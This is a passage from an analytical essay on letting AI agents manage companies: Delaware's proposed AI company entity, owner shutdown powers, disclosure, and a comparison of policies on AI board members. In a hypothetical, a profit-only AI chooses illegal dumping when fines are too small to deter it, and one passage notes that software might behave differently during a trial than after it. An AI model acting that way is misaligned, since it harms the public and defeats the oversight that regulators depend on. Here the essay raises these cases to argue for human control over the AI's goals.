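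Critics disagree about whether the owner would get too much protection or too little. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would protect owners as intended. Jenkins objects to the aim, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

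#### Removal and disclosure

An AIC's manager would be easy to remove. The owner could replace the AI agent or dissolve the company at any time, and would have to swear in advance that it could shut the agent down. The Secretary of State could stop a trial immediately on reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing, and creditors could ask a court to dissolve the company.

Outsiders would see much less. Trading partners would learn the owner's name, the trial's end date and where to complain. The AI manager would have to record every action it took, but the public could not inspect what the company gave the regulators. The overseeing committee would have to publish a final report, but not the underlying records. Someone harmed by an AIC they had never dealt with might not know that it was part of a trial.

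In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity would make an AI agent's conduct traceable and give victims a clear target for their claims. But victims can already bring claims against the owner of an ordinary company that uses AI badly, so the new identity helps them only if the AIC has more money, or keeps better records, than the owner would. Enriques and Zetzsche's question about who controls the technology also applies to its regulators. Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee. The Next Web points out that an official who would run the scheme wrote the plan with the founder of a firm building it. Delaware also gets about a third of its revenue from corporate taxes and fees.

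On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubted that sandboxes would work for this kind of software, because an algorithm might behave differently during a trial and would keep changing afterwards. A two-year trial with willing business partners could still reveal ordinary failures, such as unpaid bills or lost records. It would be a weaker test of how an AI manager behaves when a large fraud would be profitable and hard to detect.

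### What goals should the software have?

Some scholars, including Petrin, expect machines to run companies eventually, whatever the current law. Such forecasts have been too early before. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon foresaw automated executives and expected the main changes by 1985, according to *Development of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Systems for Corporate Management* (Romanova, 2024). But software is far more capable now, so it makes sense to ask what rules a machine-run company would need.

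Armour and Eidenmüller's *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) gives most weight to the goals people set for the software. Suppose a company could save 5 million dollars by dumping waste illegally, with a one-in-ten chance of a 20-million-dollar fine. The expected fine is 2 million, so a system told only to maximise profit would dump the waste. The fine would have to exceed 50 million to deter it. If the company had only 10 million to lose, no fine could deter the system, because the expected loss could never exceed 1 million.

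Human managers can also calculate whether breaking the law would be profitable, but some would refuse to break it out of conscience or fear of prison. A machine-run company would need an instruction to obey the law even when breaking it pays. Somebody would also have to decide how it should weigh shareholders' profits against workers' safety, which human boards often leave vague. The Delaware draft does not settle this. It defines an AI agent as software with "specific, predetermined goals", but the public filing has to describe only the nature, purpose and scope of the business. An AIC could state that it trades in industrial pumps without revealing what its manager is trying to maximise.

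According to Romanova's summary of Florian Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018), a board or management team that includes both people and machines needs rules on which of them decides what. A law could, for example, let software approve routine spending but reserve mergers and changes to the software's own goals for humans. Control over the goals matters most, because whoever can change them can indirectly change every other decision.

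In a 2025 dissertation, Romanova proposes a separate "algorithmic law" for autonomous management systems, arguing that groups of people and technical systems differ in nature. Such systems would work in a "dedicated operational context" rather than have the legal status of people. Romanova cites Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as an example of the wrong approach. Li, by contrast, would hold AI directors to standards similar to those for humans, with some adjustments.

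Rules that a computer can apply directly suit some of a board's work. Romanova's prototype, for example, includes checks on data about gender diversity and on companies that manipulate the value of their subsidiaries. Such rules suit business judgment less well. Enriques and Zetzsche point out that laws and contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, and that boards exist partly to fill the gaps. Current AI can help fill those gaps, but an algorithmic law could not specify the right answer in advance.

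### Three policies compared

Legislators could keep the rule that only humans may be directors, let companies appoint an AI as a disclosed adviser or observer, or allow it to be a voting director under certain conditions. In the table, the second policy is assumed to require companies to name the system and whoever controls it. The third is assumed to require this too, along with a public record of votes and either insurance or a sponsor.

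| Policy | Who pays for harm | Who can remove the decider | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | The company, and sometimes its directors | Shareholders can remove the directors, who can stop using the software | The directors' names, but usually not their use of AI |
| Disclosed adviser or observer | The same, plus the supplier for defects if the law or contract says so | The same | Which system the board uses and who controls it |
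| Voting director under conditions | The company, then the insurer or sponsor | Shareholders or a court, if managers cannot change the system themselves | The above, plus how the AI voted |

Keeping the human-only rule makes it clear who is responsible, but makes it easy to overlook how much influence the software has. A ban on AI directors does not stop a board from approving whatever its software recommends.

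Letting AI systems serve as voting directors could reveal more about how they are used, but only under strict conditions. SKAI has a vote, and outsiders still don't know how it has voted or who writes its instructions. Pugh (2019), in *Why Not Appoint an Algorithm to Your Corporate Board?*, notes that an algorithm would not share human directors' limits on time and attention. Romanova adds that autonomous systems could help countries and companies with too few skilled managers. An AI adviser without a vote would offer both advantages and leave the humans responsible, so the extra benefit of a vote is doubtful.

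A director does have one advantage over an adviser, because managers cannot stop inviting it to meetings. The law could give an AI adviser some of that protection without a seat by requiring the board to record the system's recommendations in the minutes, explain any decision to reject them, and get the independent directors' consent before changing the system's instructions or switching it off. Having to explain rejections might push directors to agree with the system too often, so that requirement would be best limited to decisions where human directors are least independent, such as buying a company from the founder's friend.

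On present evidence, allowing AI as a disclosed adviser is the best of the three policies. It keeps people on the board who can pay damages and explain decisions, and it makes the software's role visible with little added burden. Li's argument could still justify giving AI a vote later. Researchers could change the names in the papers from past deals in which a founder or manager had a personal interest, give them to AI advisers, and compare the advice with what the human directors approved. If the systems rejected many of the bad deals and few of the good ones, even when managers had prepared the papers, legislators would have a much stronger reason to allow AI directors.
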